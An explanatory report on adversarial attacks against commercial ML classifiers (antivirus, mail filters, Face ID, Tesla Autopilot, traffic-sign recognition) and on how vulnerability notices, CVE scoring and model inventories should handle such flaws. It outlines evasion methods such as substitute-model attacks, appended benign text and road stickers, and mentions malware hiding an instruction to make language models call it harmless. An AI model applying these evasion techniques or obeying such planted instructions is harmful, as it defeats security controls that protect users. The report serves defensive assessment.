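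In the same notice, the vendor described the flaw as "fully remediated". On 7 September, however, Skylight reported that the trick still worked on the home edition. The vendor had told Skylight that the enterprise edition was fixed, but Skylight couldn't check this. The vendor's general statement evidently did not hold for every product containing the model, so a customer with both editions would have needed to test each one.

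### A mail filter and a face lock

The Cylance researchers had the model on their own computer, but in another case from 2019, attackers could work without it. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in the US database of known software vulnerabilities, describes how Proofpoint Email Protection, a mail filter for organisations, wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it handled. Anyone who collected enough of these messages could train a copy of the classifier, use it to study which features raised or lowered the score, and write malicious messages that scored well.

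MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes the discovery to researchers at the firm Silent Break Security. They used such a copy to get past the live system, much as Biggio and colleagues had used substitutes on PDF files. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's version of the entry, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. That rating is for the flaw in general, and the consequences could be much worse for an organisation that relies on this filter alone to stop malicious attachments.

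Removing the scores from the headers would not stop a message that already gets past the filter, so a defender has to address the leak and the classifier's weakness separately.

Apple's list of security fixes for iOS 13, also from 2019, includes a flaw in Face ID, the face recognition that unlocks an iPhone (CVE-2019-8760). Apple reports that a three-dimensional model built to look like the phone's owner could unlock the phone, and that it responded by improving Face ID's machine learning models. The flaw affected every phone with the earlier versions of these models. An attacker would have had to build a new likeness for each victim, whereas the text that fooled Cylance could be copied from one file to the next.

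### Stickers on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on two camera-based functions of a Tesla Model S. The first was the automatic wipers, which use a neural network to give pictures from a camera behind the windscreen a rain score between 0 and 1. The lab had broken into the car's computer, so it could feed altered pictures directly to the network and read the score.

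Each trial took at least a second, so estimating gradients or training a substitute would have been too slow. Tencent Keen Security Lab instead started with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the best found so far. This raised the network's score for one picture from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with barely visible changes, and the wipers started. Tesla had converted the network to 8-bit arithmetic, but this evidently didn't protect it.

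The noise pattern covered the whole picture, so it could not be used outside the computer. The lab therefore showed patterns on a television in front of the car, used the car's rain score to guide its search, and found one that started the wipers on a dry windscreen. Tesla replied that drivers would not face this situation in the real world and can always operate the wipers by hand.

The second function was lane recognition, where an error can be far more dangerous. The lab first tried to make the system miss a real lane line. This worked only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and the lab concluded that the system was quite robust against such attacks. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many pictures of broken and partly covered lines.

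Adding a false line was much easier. The lab put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection. With Autosteer, Tesla's automatic steering, switched on, the car followed the stickers as if they continued its lane and headed into the oncoming lane. The lab describes only this scene and gives no success rate, so the test shows that the error is possible but not how often it would occur.

Tesla answered that this was "not a real-world concern", because drivers can override the system at any time and should always be ready to do so. Tesla was addressing the consequences of the error, without disputing that the car made it. Its argument also depends on the driver noticing in time, which is less certain with small stickers than with a patch that covers a line.

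### Why laboratory attacks often fail on cars

The Tesla tests involved a single car model, and many studies of traffic signs have used no car at all. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the commercial systems in four car models from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold there in 2023.

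The researchers chose three published attacks that put stickers on a sign so that a classifier no longer detects it. They first repeated the attacks on the research models they were designed for, with success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%. The original papers had reported 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%, so errors in reproducing the attacks are unlikely to explain the later results on the cars. They then tested the cars on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs with stickers made using public models.

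Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model, 28 had no effect and the other two succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. For one of the two successful combinations, the original paper reported a transfer rate below 20%, so laboratory results can also underestimate the danger to a particular car.

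An affected car reliably misses a certain altered sign, regardless of how the other three models perform. Wang and colleagues do not name the car models they tested, so drivers and fleet operators cannot tell from the study whether their own cars are affected.

One likely reason so many of the attacks failed is that commercial systems keep a detected sign's type and position in memory until the car has passed the sign. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds. To hide a sign from a commercial system, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it, because a single correct detection defeats the attack.

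A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that the car has n chances to detect the sign, that the attack succeeds with probability p each time, and that the chances are independent. Then

P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 chances, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it for the whole approach only 12% of the time. A false sign that the classifier accepts 10% of the time at each moment gets into the car's memory 88% of the time. The true difference is smaller, because successive camera pictures are similar and so the chances are not independent. Making a false sign appear is still easier than hiding a real one, however, and Wang and colleagues prove that hiding a sign from such a system is never the easier of the two.

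When Wang and colleagues recalculated older results to account for the memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. The memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on the cars, because adversarial inputs often transfer poorly between models anyway. Wang and colleagues call the memory one potential major factor.

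The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs. They give no reason to think a car would ignore a false sign, and the calculation suggests that the same memory makes false-sign attacks easier. Lane recognition works differently, but Keen Lab's results fit this pattern. A few small stickers created a false lane line, while hiding a real one took conspicuous patches.

### What criminals have done

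All the cases so far are demonstrations by researchers. Criminal use is much harder to document, and the public collections mix it with demonstrations. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes Skylight's account of Cylance among its reports. MITRE labels each case in ATLAS as either an exercise or an incident. The July 2026 version contains 68 cases, 18 of them labeled incidents. The incident label doesn't always mean a crime, because one of the 18 is about security researchers who found a badly protected code store at the face recognition company Clearview AI.

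In five of the incidents, somebody prepared an input to deceive a classifier or a face recognition system:

| Incident | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax system, from 2018 | Two people hijacked the camera used for face recognition and sent invoices from a shell company | They collected $77 million |
| California unemployment benefits, 2020–21 | One man wore the same wigs in selfies and on forged driving licences | He received at least $3.4 million |
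| Phishing pages, 2022 | Unknown attackers altered company logos by hand | They fooled the logo classifier, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages |
| ProKYC, 2024 | A criminal group sold a tool that makes false identity documents and deepfake selfie videos | The tool was on sale; ATLAS gives no number of successful frauds |
| "Skynet" malware, 2025 | An unknown author hid an instruction in the program to make language models report it as harmless | It had no effect on the models that the security firm Check Point tested |

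The two cases with known losses involved little that this report would call a perturbation. In California, the face comparison was correct, because the selfie and the licence photograph showed the same man, but the licence was forged and should not have been accepted. In Shanghai, the attackers replaced the camera's picture. A more robust face classifier might not have prevented either fraud, but a better check of the document or the camera might have.

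The phishing case is the clearest example of criminals using adversarial inputs. The pages got past the classifier that compares logos, but the system as a whole still detected them, which supports CERT's advice to rely on more than one kind of detection.

Only the Skynet case is from 2025 or later. ATLAS lists six other incidents from that period, but they concern things like malicious software packages, malware that uses a language model to receive or write commands, and copying a model through its answers. This doesn't prove that attacks on classifiers are rare, because ATLAS collects selected cases and doesn't count all incidents. A malicious file that a classifier misses also leaves no alert to investigate. Even if somebody finds the file later, it may not be obvious that its author altered it to fool a classifier.

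### Do real attackers compute gradients?

For the phishing case, ATLAS cites a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. The title expresses a common objection to research on adversarial inputs, that it studies elaborate mathematical attacks while criminals use simple tricks. The five known incidents fit this objection, since ATLAS mentions no gradient in any of them and the attackers used wigs, forged documents, edited logos and a hijacked camera.

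The common reply that simple tricks exploit the same weakness as gradient attacks is convincing for the Cylance model and the logo classifier. The Cylance model relied on text that was common in harmless programs but had no bearing on what a file does, and anyone could add that text. The logo classifier relied on details that the attackers could change while people still recognised the brand. A gradient would have been another way to find these weak features. The reply is not convincing for the face recognition frauds in Shanghai and California, where the attackers exploited weaknesses outside the classifier.

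Gradient-based attacks do work against commercial products when skilled people carry them out. ATLAS describes an exercise in which Kaspersky researchers attacked one of their company's malware classifiers. The classifier ran in the cloud, but the software that extracted its features ran on the user's computer, where the researchers could study it. They trained a substitute model, used its gradient to alter malicious files, and got most of them past the real classifier. MITRE's own team computed a patch on a substitute model, averaging over transformations, and printed it. The patch made a commercial face identification service mistake one person for another.

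Attackers have had little reason to use gradients while simpler methods succeed, but that may change as AI agents make gradient attacks easier. Full access to a model is also easier to get than it may seem. In 2025 the firm Skyld recovered image models from the Google Photos app for Android, including some stored in encrypted form. Records of attacks may be biased toward simpler methods, since investigators notice a crudely edited logo more easily than a small change to many pixels.

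The objection is most useful for deciding what to test first. The attack on Cylance added 60 kilobytes of text to each file, which a test limited to small perturbations would not have included. An organisation with a malware classifier should check what happens when somebody appends harmless content, and one with a camera system should try to make it detect objects that aren't there as well as miss real ones. These tests need no access to the model's weights, so a customer can run them even if the vendor reveals nothing about how the product works.

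## Does the flaw belong to the method, the model, the product or one installation?

Where a flaw lies determines who has to search for it and what they search for. If every neural network has the flaw, each organisation has to examine all the networks it runs. If the flaw is in one weights file, each organisation has to look for copies of that file and models derived from it. A vendor can name the affected versions of its own product, but only the organisation that runs an installation knows how it set the decision threshold. Software security has names for these levels, and they fit classifiers fairly well.

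### Levels of a vulnerability

Spring and colleagues use "vulnerability" for any conditions or behaviour that allow somebody to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A description of a vulnerability can be more or less specific. The broadest is a category, such as "buffer overflow", a common programming mistake. A narrower one is a vulnerability in a particular product, such as version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server. The narrowest is an instance, which is one computer that runs this version.

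Spring and colleagues separately classify flaws by which part of the technology is at fault. A configuration flaw arises when somebody sets up a sound product badly, while an implementation flaw is in the program the vendor distributes. A protocol flaw is in the agreed rules for exchanging data between devices, so every program that follows the rules has it. An algorithm flaw is more fundamental still, because it is in a mathematical procedure. MD5, for example, computes a digest, a short code meant to identify a file, but attackers can make two different files with the same digest.

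A trained model is hard to place on this scale. A developer distributes it in versions, like a program, but it has no faulty line of code to correct. Spring and colleagues treat it as a product, which gives an operator four places to look:

| Where the flaw lies | Example | Who can correct it | What an operator searches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Attackers can fool networks trained by gradient descent | Nobody completely, so far | Every classifier that takes input from outsiders |
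| Model object | One printed pattern hides people from a published detector | The model's developer | Copies of the file and models derived from it |
| Product | The software counts text that a program never uses | The vendor | Affected product versions |
| Configuration | A door camera has too high a threshold | The organisation that runs the camera | Its own settings |

One incident can involve several levels. In the earlier example, a door camera misses a person whom a phone app still reports. Lowering the camera's threshold would correct the error, but the weakness that let the score fall is in the model, which both installations use.

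### A note about every neural network

In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published note VU#425163, which places the flaw in the algorithm. The note covers every neural network trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting the weights to lower the loss. According to CERT/CC, an attacker who can influence the input and knows something about the model or its data can, with enough effort, make the model output any label. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this took between seconds and weeks of computing on ordinary hardware.

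In mathematical terms, CERT/CC's claim is that for an input x with label y there is an altered input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ < ε and the network gives x′ a different label y′ of the attacker's choice

CERT/CC's claim depends on ε, the limit on how much the input may change, but CERT/CC doesn't specify a value. The claim can't hold for every ε, because a network's scores normally change continuously with the input, so a small enough change won't alter a label that leads by any margin. If ε is very large, the claim is trivial, since the attacker could swap in another picture. Between these extremes, the attacker's success depends heavily on ε, as in the digit experiment by Hummel and colleagues.

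The note also doesn't help an operator decide which classifiers to deal with first. Suppose a company runs 40 classifiers, of which 38 are neural networks. The note applies equally to all 38, whether they sort holiday photographs or unlock doors. If the other two are random forests, the note doesn't cover them, although Demontis and colleagues fooled random forests with inputs crafted against other models. To set priorities, the company needs to know which classifiers take input from strangers and how much harm an error would do.

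CERT/CC notified no vendors and listed none, because the note describes no specific product. It left the severity fields blank, so the page shows a score of 0, and software that treats the 0 as a rating would rank the flaw last. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, tests with known attacks, and the usual layers of protection around any software. This advice is reasonable but is the same for all 38 networks.

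### From 10.0 to 5.1

Spring and colleagues, who include three of the note's four authors, consider in their paper what would happen if the flaw received a CVE number. The CVE Program assigns these numbers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name. Many organisations then rank the flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers about how easy an attack is and what its consequences are into a score from 0 to 10.

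Analysts are supposed to score a flaw by its reasonable worst case. For a flaw in an algorithm, this could be almost anything, and Spring and colleagues chose a self-driving car crash. They assumed an attacker who works over a network, needs no account or help from a user, and can automate the attack. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, even though they assumed that no confidential data would leak. They suspected that the scoring system was unsuitable for such flaws.

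A real product shows how much the score depends on the assumed setting. In April 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-26644, an adversarial input flaw in Windows Hello, the feature that lets people sign in to a computer with their face or fingerprint. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a public vulnerability database, gives a score of 5.1. Microsoft answered four of the eight questions differently from Spring and colleagues. Changing the answers one after another in the CVSS formula gives these scores:

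| Question | Answer for the algorithm | Answer for Windows Hello | Score after this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From where can the attacker act? | Over a network | Locally | 9.0 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | High complexity | 7.8 |
| Does the harm spread beyond the vulnerable part? | Yes | No | 6.7 |
| Does the system become unavailable? | Yes, seriously | No | 5.1 |

All four answers depend on the product and its surroundings, so they are unknown for an algorithm and often for a model file. An operator who uses a shared model should therefore assess severity separately for each use.

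### The adversarial T-shirt

Spring and colleagues also tried out the idea of giving a CVE number to a model object. They used Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two object detectors, which are models that find and label the things in a picture. The detectors had different designs, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, but both were trained on COCO, a public collection of pictures.

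The imaginary entry, nicknamed "CVE-tee", listed one published version of each detector as affected. Xu and colleagues had not released their code or said exactly which model files they used, so Spring and colleagues inferred the affected versions from the paper. In a real notice, relying on inference would be a reason to mark the two files as under investigation until somebody had tested them.

An entry about a specific model and pattern allows more concrete advice than one about gradient descent. A site with its own staff could require a uniform without such patterns. It could also switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

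But few people could use the entry to find out whether they have the flaw. The developers of Faster R-CNN released it for one programming environment and later for another, and other people then rebuilt it for several more. These versions have different weights, and the T-shirt may or may not work on any given one. Spring and colleagues also expected a severity score above 9.0, because the same detector could be counting shoppers or guarding a laboratory.

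### Should models have CVE numbers?

A shared CVE number would help operators learn of a flaw that researchers already know about. It can also trigger work automatically, because many scanning tools identify a program's version and look up its CVE numbers. US government agencies must patch "known" vulnerabilities, which in practice usually means those in the national database, where each entry needs a CVE number. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for adding AI vulnerabilities to the existing system because defenders already use it.

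The part of this argument about automation is weak for models. A scanner can recognise a version of Apache, but it usually can't tell which weights file is inside an app. Spring and colleagues expected that, for some years at least, staff would have to find affected systems mostly by hand, using notes in their inventories. NIST has also cut back on adding details such as severity to the national database. The Record reported in 2026 that the agency had given up on clearing its backlog and planned to mark backlogged entries from before March 2026 as "Not Scheduled".

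One argument against giving models CVE numbers is that the flaw has no fix. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have an entry that might stay open indefinitely. Nobody would know whom to warn either, because no list exists of the products that use a given model. Researchers might also stop sharing their models if they saw a CVE number as a black mark.

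NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for assigning a CVE number to a flaw in a model. The model must have failed at its intended task in a way that violates security, and the problem must be specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and correct it. NVIDIA thinks almost no attack on a model passes either test. It compares a model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through. The one possible exception it allows is a deliberate backdoor, because people can track the specific file that contains the poisoned weights.

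NVIDIA is right about the general susceptibility of models, and VU#425163 illustrates the problem. But NVIDIA's argument fails for fixable flaws specific to one model. The text that got malicious files past Cylance's antivirus product exploited features of that model, and the vendor could remove some of them. A malware classifier is also meant to handle hostile files, so its vendor can't reasonably blame the application for letting one through. A number is worth assigning if the entry identifies the model or product version, describes an input that reproduces the error, and lists what users can do.

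Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation. They expected at most several hundred entries for models per year, compared with about 20,000 CVE numbers for all software in 2019. That estimate may now be too low, since AI agents can try to attack a published defence for a few dollars.

### The CVE rules in 2026

In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey that asked members of its AI working group which cases should get a CVE number. By October the group had drafted guidance for companies that release AI products, and it told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

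The organisations that assign the numbers, many of them software vendors, now follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August. The rules barely mention AI, but several of them matter for classifiers:

| Rule | Likely consequence for a classifier |
|---|---|
| The type of technology must not be the sole basis for a decision | "It is only a model" is not a sufficient reason to refuse a number |
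| A vulnerability should get a number whether or not a fix exists | The lack of a known fix is not a reason to refuse either |
| Getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability, with some exceptions | A single altered file that a malware classifier misses probably gets no number |
| Products that share the vulnerable code get one number, and unclear cases should get separate ones | Products with the same weights file may share a number, while fine-tuned descendants may get several |
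| A product that was never publicly available should not get a number | A company's in-house classifier stays out of the system |

The rule on imperfect detection, which the CVE Program reworded in August, probably affects the most classifiers. Every spam filter, malware classifier and deepfake detector makes mistakes, so a vendor could describe almost any evasion as a normal limitation. The rule makes exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific vulnerability in its implementation. The case for an exception is stronger when one text works on most malicious files than when a single altered file evades detection. A face lock is easier to treat as vulnerable, because it controls access and its vendor explicitly promises that it will keep impostors out.

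If a vendor says a flaw in its product is a vulnerability, the other numbering organisations should normally agree. If the vendor says it isn't one, the finder can dispute the decision. When a numbering organisation can't reach a clear decision after a serious effort, it should assign a number.

A flaw in a classifier that runs only on a vendor's servers may have no CVE number. OpenAI, for example, generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for server-side problems. Customers can't install a fix for such a model, but they still need to know which past decisions it may have got wrong.

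### A category with few entries

MITRE's public list of software and hardware weaknesses has had an entry for this kind of flaw since 2018. The entry, *CWE-1039*, describes a product that uses automatic recognition but "does not properly detect or handle" inputs altered to cause a wrong result. By this definition, a product whose classifier still makes these errors could avoid the weakness by handling them safely.

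The category is very broad and also covers prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety rules. MITRE accepts it as a label for a specific vulnerability only after careful review. In July 2026 GCVE listed only three separate vulnerabilities under it: the one in Windows Hello, one in a chatbot, and an ordinary software flaw in Cisco products that inspect network traffic. The Face ID and Proofpoint flaws of 2019 have CVE numbers but are missing from the list, so an operator who searches by category will miss them.

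Some of MITRE's advice is also out of date. It recommends defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already defeated in 2016. It recommends transforming inputs before classification, but CERT/CC warned in VU#425163 that this fails when the attacker knows about the transformation. So a vendor can't show that its product is fixed just by following the entry's advice.

### A withdrawn antivirus note

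A recent case from ordinary software shows how CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerability from a trick. On 9 March 2026 it published a note about ZIP archives, which hold other files in compressed form. If an attacker falsifies the part of the archive that identifies the compression method, some antivirus programs can't unpack the contents to scan them. SC Media reported the flaw as CVE-2026-0866.

Two weeks later, CERT/CC's *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines* (2026) withdrew the finding. CERT/CC had believed the usual tools on Windows and Linux could open the altered archives. Further tests showed they couldn't, so a victim would need a special program to extract the malicious file. CERT/CC therefore classified the method as obfuscation that doesn't meaningfully cross a security boundary.

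For classifiers, this reasoning would depend on whether the altered input can still do harm on its own. A malicious program runs as before after harmless text is added to its end, so the reason for the retraction doesn't apply to the flaw in Cylance's product. It would apply to a file altered so heavily that it can't run until another program restores it.

The case also shows that customers may learn little from a list of vendors. CERT/CC had notified 29 vendors in January, and its page still lists the status of all 29 as "Unknown". Only Cisco had sent a statement, in which it confirmed that its ClamAV scanner couldn't read such files but called this "a hardening suggestion", not a vulnerability.

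### What a usable notice contains

An operator who receives a notice needs to decide which installations to examine and have enough detail to reproduce the error there. A notice about the person classifier that a company runs in a phone app, a door camera and a server might contain the following. The figures are invented.

| Item | Example | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model digest | Digest of the weights file, plus those of known converted copies | It finds exact copies, even under another name |
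| Versions | Model 2.1 to 2.3, in camera software before 5.0 | It helps customers who can't inspect the weights file |
| Input processing | Camera shrinks each frame to 224 by 224 pixels | Other processing may remove or preserve the perturbation |
| Threshold | Camera reports a person at 0.8 or higher | The same drop in score may not change the label elsewhere |
| Kind of input | Printed patch covering up to 5% of the picture, made with full access | It shows whether an attacker could use the input on this installation |
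| Success rate | 180 of 200 pictures that the camera had first labelled correctly | It shows how reliable the attack is and how much evidence there is |

The digest should come from a hash function without MD5's weakness, such as SHA-256. Changing even one weight changes the file's digest, so a search by digest won't find fine-tuned descendants, and the notice should also name the parent model. It should describe the test that produced the success rate, because otherwise outsiders can't explain differences like the one between the finders' and the vendor's figures for Cylance.

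In the Windows Hello record, Microsoft listed eleven editions of Windows with the exact builds affected, so an administrator can easily find the computers that need the update. The record doesn't identify the model, the kind of altered input or the success rate, so another company that uses a similar recogniser couldn't tell from it whether its own product might have the same flaw.

The notice should also give each product one of four statuses:

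- **Affected:** somebody has reproduced the error on this product, or the product has the same weights file, input processing and threshold as one where the error occurs.
- **Not affected:** the vendor gives a reason, such as a different model with its own test results. The failure of one known input is a weak reason, since a new input might work.
- **Fixed:** the vendor names the first corrected version and what it changed, for example the model or the input processing.
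- **Under investigation:** the product contains the model or a relative of it, but nobody has finished testing it. The vendor gives a date for the next update.

Existing formats differ in which of these statuses they support. The CVE Program uses "affected", "unaffected" and "unknown", and also asks for fixed versions. It accepts a permanent "unknown" for a product that nobody has investigated. CERT/CC mainly names vendors in its machine-readable notes, and supports only "known affected" and "known not affected". VEX, a format for statements about individual products, supports all four statuses.

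Usually no single party has all the information. The model's developer can compute the digest, the product's vendor knows the input processing, and the operator may have changed the threshold. The CVE Board has discussed a pilot that would let suppliers add the status of their own products to an existing record about a component they use. If a pretrained backbone had such a record, each vendor could report on its own products under the same number. A company that built a classifier for its own use has to write the notice and assign the statuses itself.

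A notice doesn't have to include a working adversarial input, which attackers could copy. The CVE rules require a public description but allow numbering organisations to share further information under restricted access. A vendor could therefore describe the kind of input publicly and give the test files only to operators who need to check their installations.

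## How can an organisation list every place where the affected model runs?

A notice about a flawed classifier names a model or a product, but an organisation needs a list of installations, and usually no single record contains both. The people who trained the model know which file went into which software release, and the people who maintain the equipment know which release runs on which device. A team has to join the two groups' records, then look for converted copies, fine-tuned versions and bought products that neither group has listed.

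### An example with 640 instances

Suppose a company uses software in 640 places to recognise people in pictures, and it receives the notice about the person classifier from the previous section. All figures for this company are invented.

| Group | Instances | What they run |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 400 | The weights file that the notice describes |
| Small devices | 150 | A quantised version that the company made from that file |
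| Servers | 60 | Six models that the company's teams fine-tuned from it |
| Bought products | 20 | Vendors' classifiers, with models the company doesn't know |
| Hosted services | 10 | Classifiers on providers' computers, with models the company doesn't know |

At the start, the team has only the notice. It has to work out everything in the table, including the total.

### Fixing the search keys

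A search key is anything the team can look up in a record. Before searching, the team writes down every key that could lead to the affected model:

- the digest of the weights file, in each format in which anyone has saved it
- the model's name and version, its other names, and the name of the base model it came from
- the names and versions of products that contain it
- the names of hosted services that used it, with the first and last dates of use.

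Model names are easy to search for but unreliable. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, warn that organisations reuse and abbreviate model names, so a name should never be the only identifier. The team needs to search by both name and digest, because a name search returns some unrelated models and misses renamed copies, while a digest search returns practically no false matches but misses every copy that has changed at all.

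The entry for a hosted service needs to include the dates when each model was in use, because the provider can replace the model without renaming the service. If the service used the affected model from March to June, the organisation has to review decisions from those months even if the service no longer uses that model.

### Why a digest misses converted copies

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest. The same bytes always give the same digest, and the chance that two given files share one by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so a match practically proves that the files are identical. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest, so a team can't find similar files by searching for similar digests.

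The digest also depends on the bytes in the file, whatever numbers they represent. Here is the weight 0.5 in three formats:

| Format | Bytes (in hexadecimal) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit number | 3F 00 00 00 |
| 16-bit number | 38 00 |
| 8-bit whole number, to be multiplied by 1/128 | 40 |

Three files that store exactly the same weight in these ways have three different digests. A real conversion to 8 bits also changes most weights slightly through rounding. In the example fleet, searching for the original file's digest finds the 400 cameras but none of the other 240 instances.

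The team can find more copies of the model by collecting more digests. The conversion log may contain the digest of the quantised file. If nobody kept a log, an engineer can repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and compute the digest of the result. This fails if the conversion software has changed, or if it writes something like the current date into each file. In the example it works, and the team uses the new digest to find all 150 small devices.

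To match copies that differ only in file format, the team can load each file and compute a digest over the weights, in a fixed order and at a fixed precision. A PyTorch file and a SafeTensors file that hold the same weights will then have the same digest, but a quantised version will have a different one. The team has to unpack apps and software packages first, because the digest of a package covers everything in it. It also has to decrypt any encrypted models, like some of those in the Google Photos app, before their digests can match.

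### What a signature adds

To sign a model, the developer computes its digest and signs that digest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A signature therefore protects the search against a forged or altered list of digests, but it doesn't show that the model resists attack.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, makes a similar distinction for the component lists that software suppliers provide. A signature shows who made the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the list is accurate and complete.

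Signing can help with converted copies if the developer also signs a statement such as "the file with digest B is an 8-bit version of the file with digest A". A search for A then leads to B without anyone repeating the conversion. But signatures and digests are useful only if somebody checks them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed 1,156 program files that use models from Hugging Face, a public collection of more than two million models. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's digest or origin before loading it. The programs might make such checks elsewhere, but a team shouldn't rely on that.

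### Querying the records

Friedman and Leiserson say that information about models may already exist in internal code stores, development pipelines and company-wide planning systems. The table shows what the team in the example can learn from five common records.

| Record | What the team finds there | What it can't find there |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry (a store of trained models and their versions) | The original file, the quantised version and the six fine-tuned models | Where any of them runs |
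| Container images (packages with a server program and the files it needs) | Model files on many of the servers | Models that a program downloads when it starts |
| Device management system | The 400 cameras and 150 small devices, with their software versions | Which model each software version contains |
| Cloud endpoints (network addresses where programs accept input) | Servers and hosted services in use | The weights behind a provider's address |
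| Purchasing records | The 20 products and 10 services | Their models, and anything the company got free of charge |

By joining two records, the team can list the affected instances without inspecting the cameras. According to the release notes, camera software 4.8 contains the affected file, and the device management system lists 400 cameras with that version. Comparing the digest on the cameras is still worthwhile, because an update may have failed. If a camera has been offline for a month, the team should assume that it still runs the last version it reported.

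If a program downloads a model by name, the container image holds only that name, and the file may differ from one download to the next. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hugging Face advises developers to specify an exact revision of a model but doesn't enforce this. The team should search the program's code for the name and compute the digest of the file saved on the server.

Two overlapping records also give a rough idea of how many instances are missing from both. If one record lists n₁ instances, another lists n₂, and m appear in both, the total is about

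N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose the team finds 48 servers through container images and 40 through cloud endpoints, with 32 in both. The estimated total is 48 × 40 / 32 = 60 servers. The two lists together have 48 + 40 − 32 = 56, so about four are still missing, and the team finds them in the cloud provider's bills. The formula is valid only if being in one record doesn't change a server's chance of being in the other. In practice, a server set up informally is probably absent from both, so the estimate tends to be too low.

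### Following derived models

The team starts with the affected model and adds its parent, because the flaw may lie in a backbone they share. It then adds every model listed as a child of one of these, and repeats this step until it finds no new models. It includes quantised, merged and distilled versions as well as fine-tuned ones.

In the example, the registry's parent field lists the affected model for four of the six fine-tuned models, which run on 45 servers. Somebody left the field empty for the other two, which run on 15 servers. The team can see these two models in the registry but has no record connecting them to the notice. Friedman and Leiserson expect lineage to be hardest to document after extensive retraining or when a developer has merged several models.

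The study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how far such a search has to reach, although it concerns other kinds of flaw. They followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a database run by the security firm Protect AI had flagged. A model was flagged if a scanner found one of three problems: a file that can run harmful code when a program loads it, a backdoor in the model's structure, or unsafe operations that run when somebody uses the model. A flag doesn't mean that the scanner tested the model with adversarial inputs, so the study doesn't show how common adversarial weaknesses are.

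| Where Nguyen and colleagues looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 flagged models (22.1%), named in 5,040 code repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages from repositories that named 68 flagged models |
| Parent declared on Hugging Face | 3,765 flagged models (22.2%) |
| Children declared on Hugging Face | 419 models derived from 136 flagged ones |
| Public web applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 applications that named 657 flagged models |

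Of the two figures of about 22%, one is the share of flagged models that appear in public code, and the other is the share that declare a parent. A model without a declared parent may have no parent, or its developer may not have filled in the field, so the study can't show how many descendants go unrecorded.

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 code repositories, 82 web applications and 24 fine-tuned models. Container images published from five of the repositories also included it. Searching only the list of fine-tuned models would have missed most of these uses.

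The figure of 5,040 counts repositories, not running installations. The most-mentioned flagged model, which accounted for 350 of them, was made for software tests. Nguyen and colleagues still consider their counts a likely lower bound, because they searched for exact names in public code and would have missed private code and any model that somebody had downloaded and renamed. A company has better access to its own systems, but a search by name can still miss renamed copies.

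### Asking suppliers for an SBOM for AI

For the 20 bought products, the team depends on the vendors. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of the components in software, and an SBOM for AI also covers models and datasets. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) proposes 50 fields for such a list, grouped into seven clusters. Its publishers, which include Germany's BSI and the US agency CISA, released it in May 2026.

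| Cluster | Fields | Use in this search |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Shows who made the SBOM and when, and whether one component derives from another |
| System level properties | 9 | Lists the models in the product and the processing of its input |
| Models | 13 | Gives each model's name, identifier, version, digest and lineage |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Reveals shared training data, which can make attacks transfer |
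| Infrastructure | 2 | May reveal a chip that runs only quantised models |
| Security properties | 4 | Links to known vulnerabilities |
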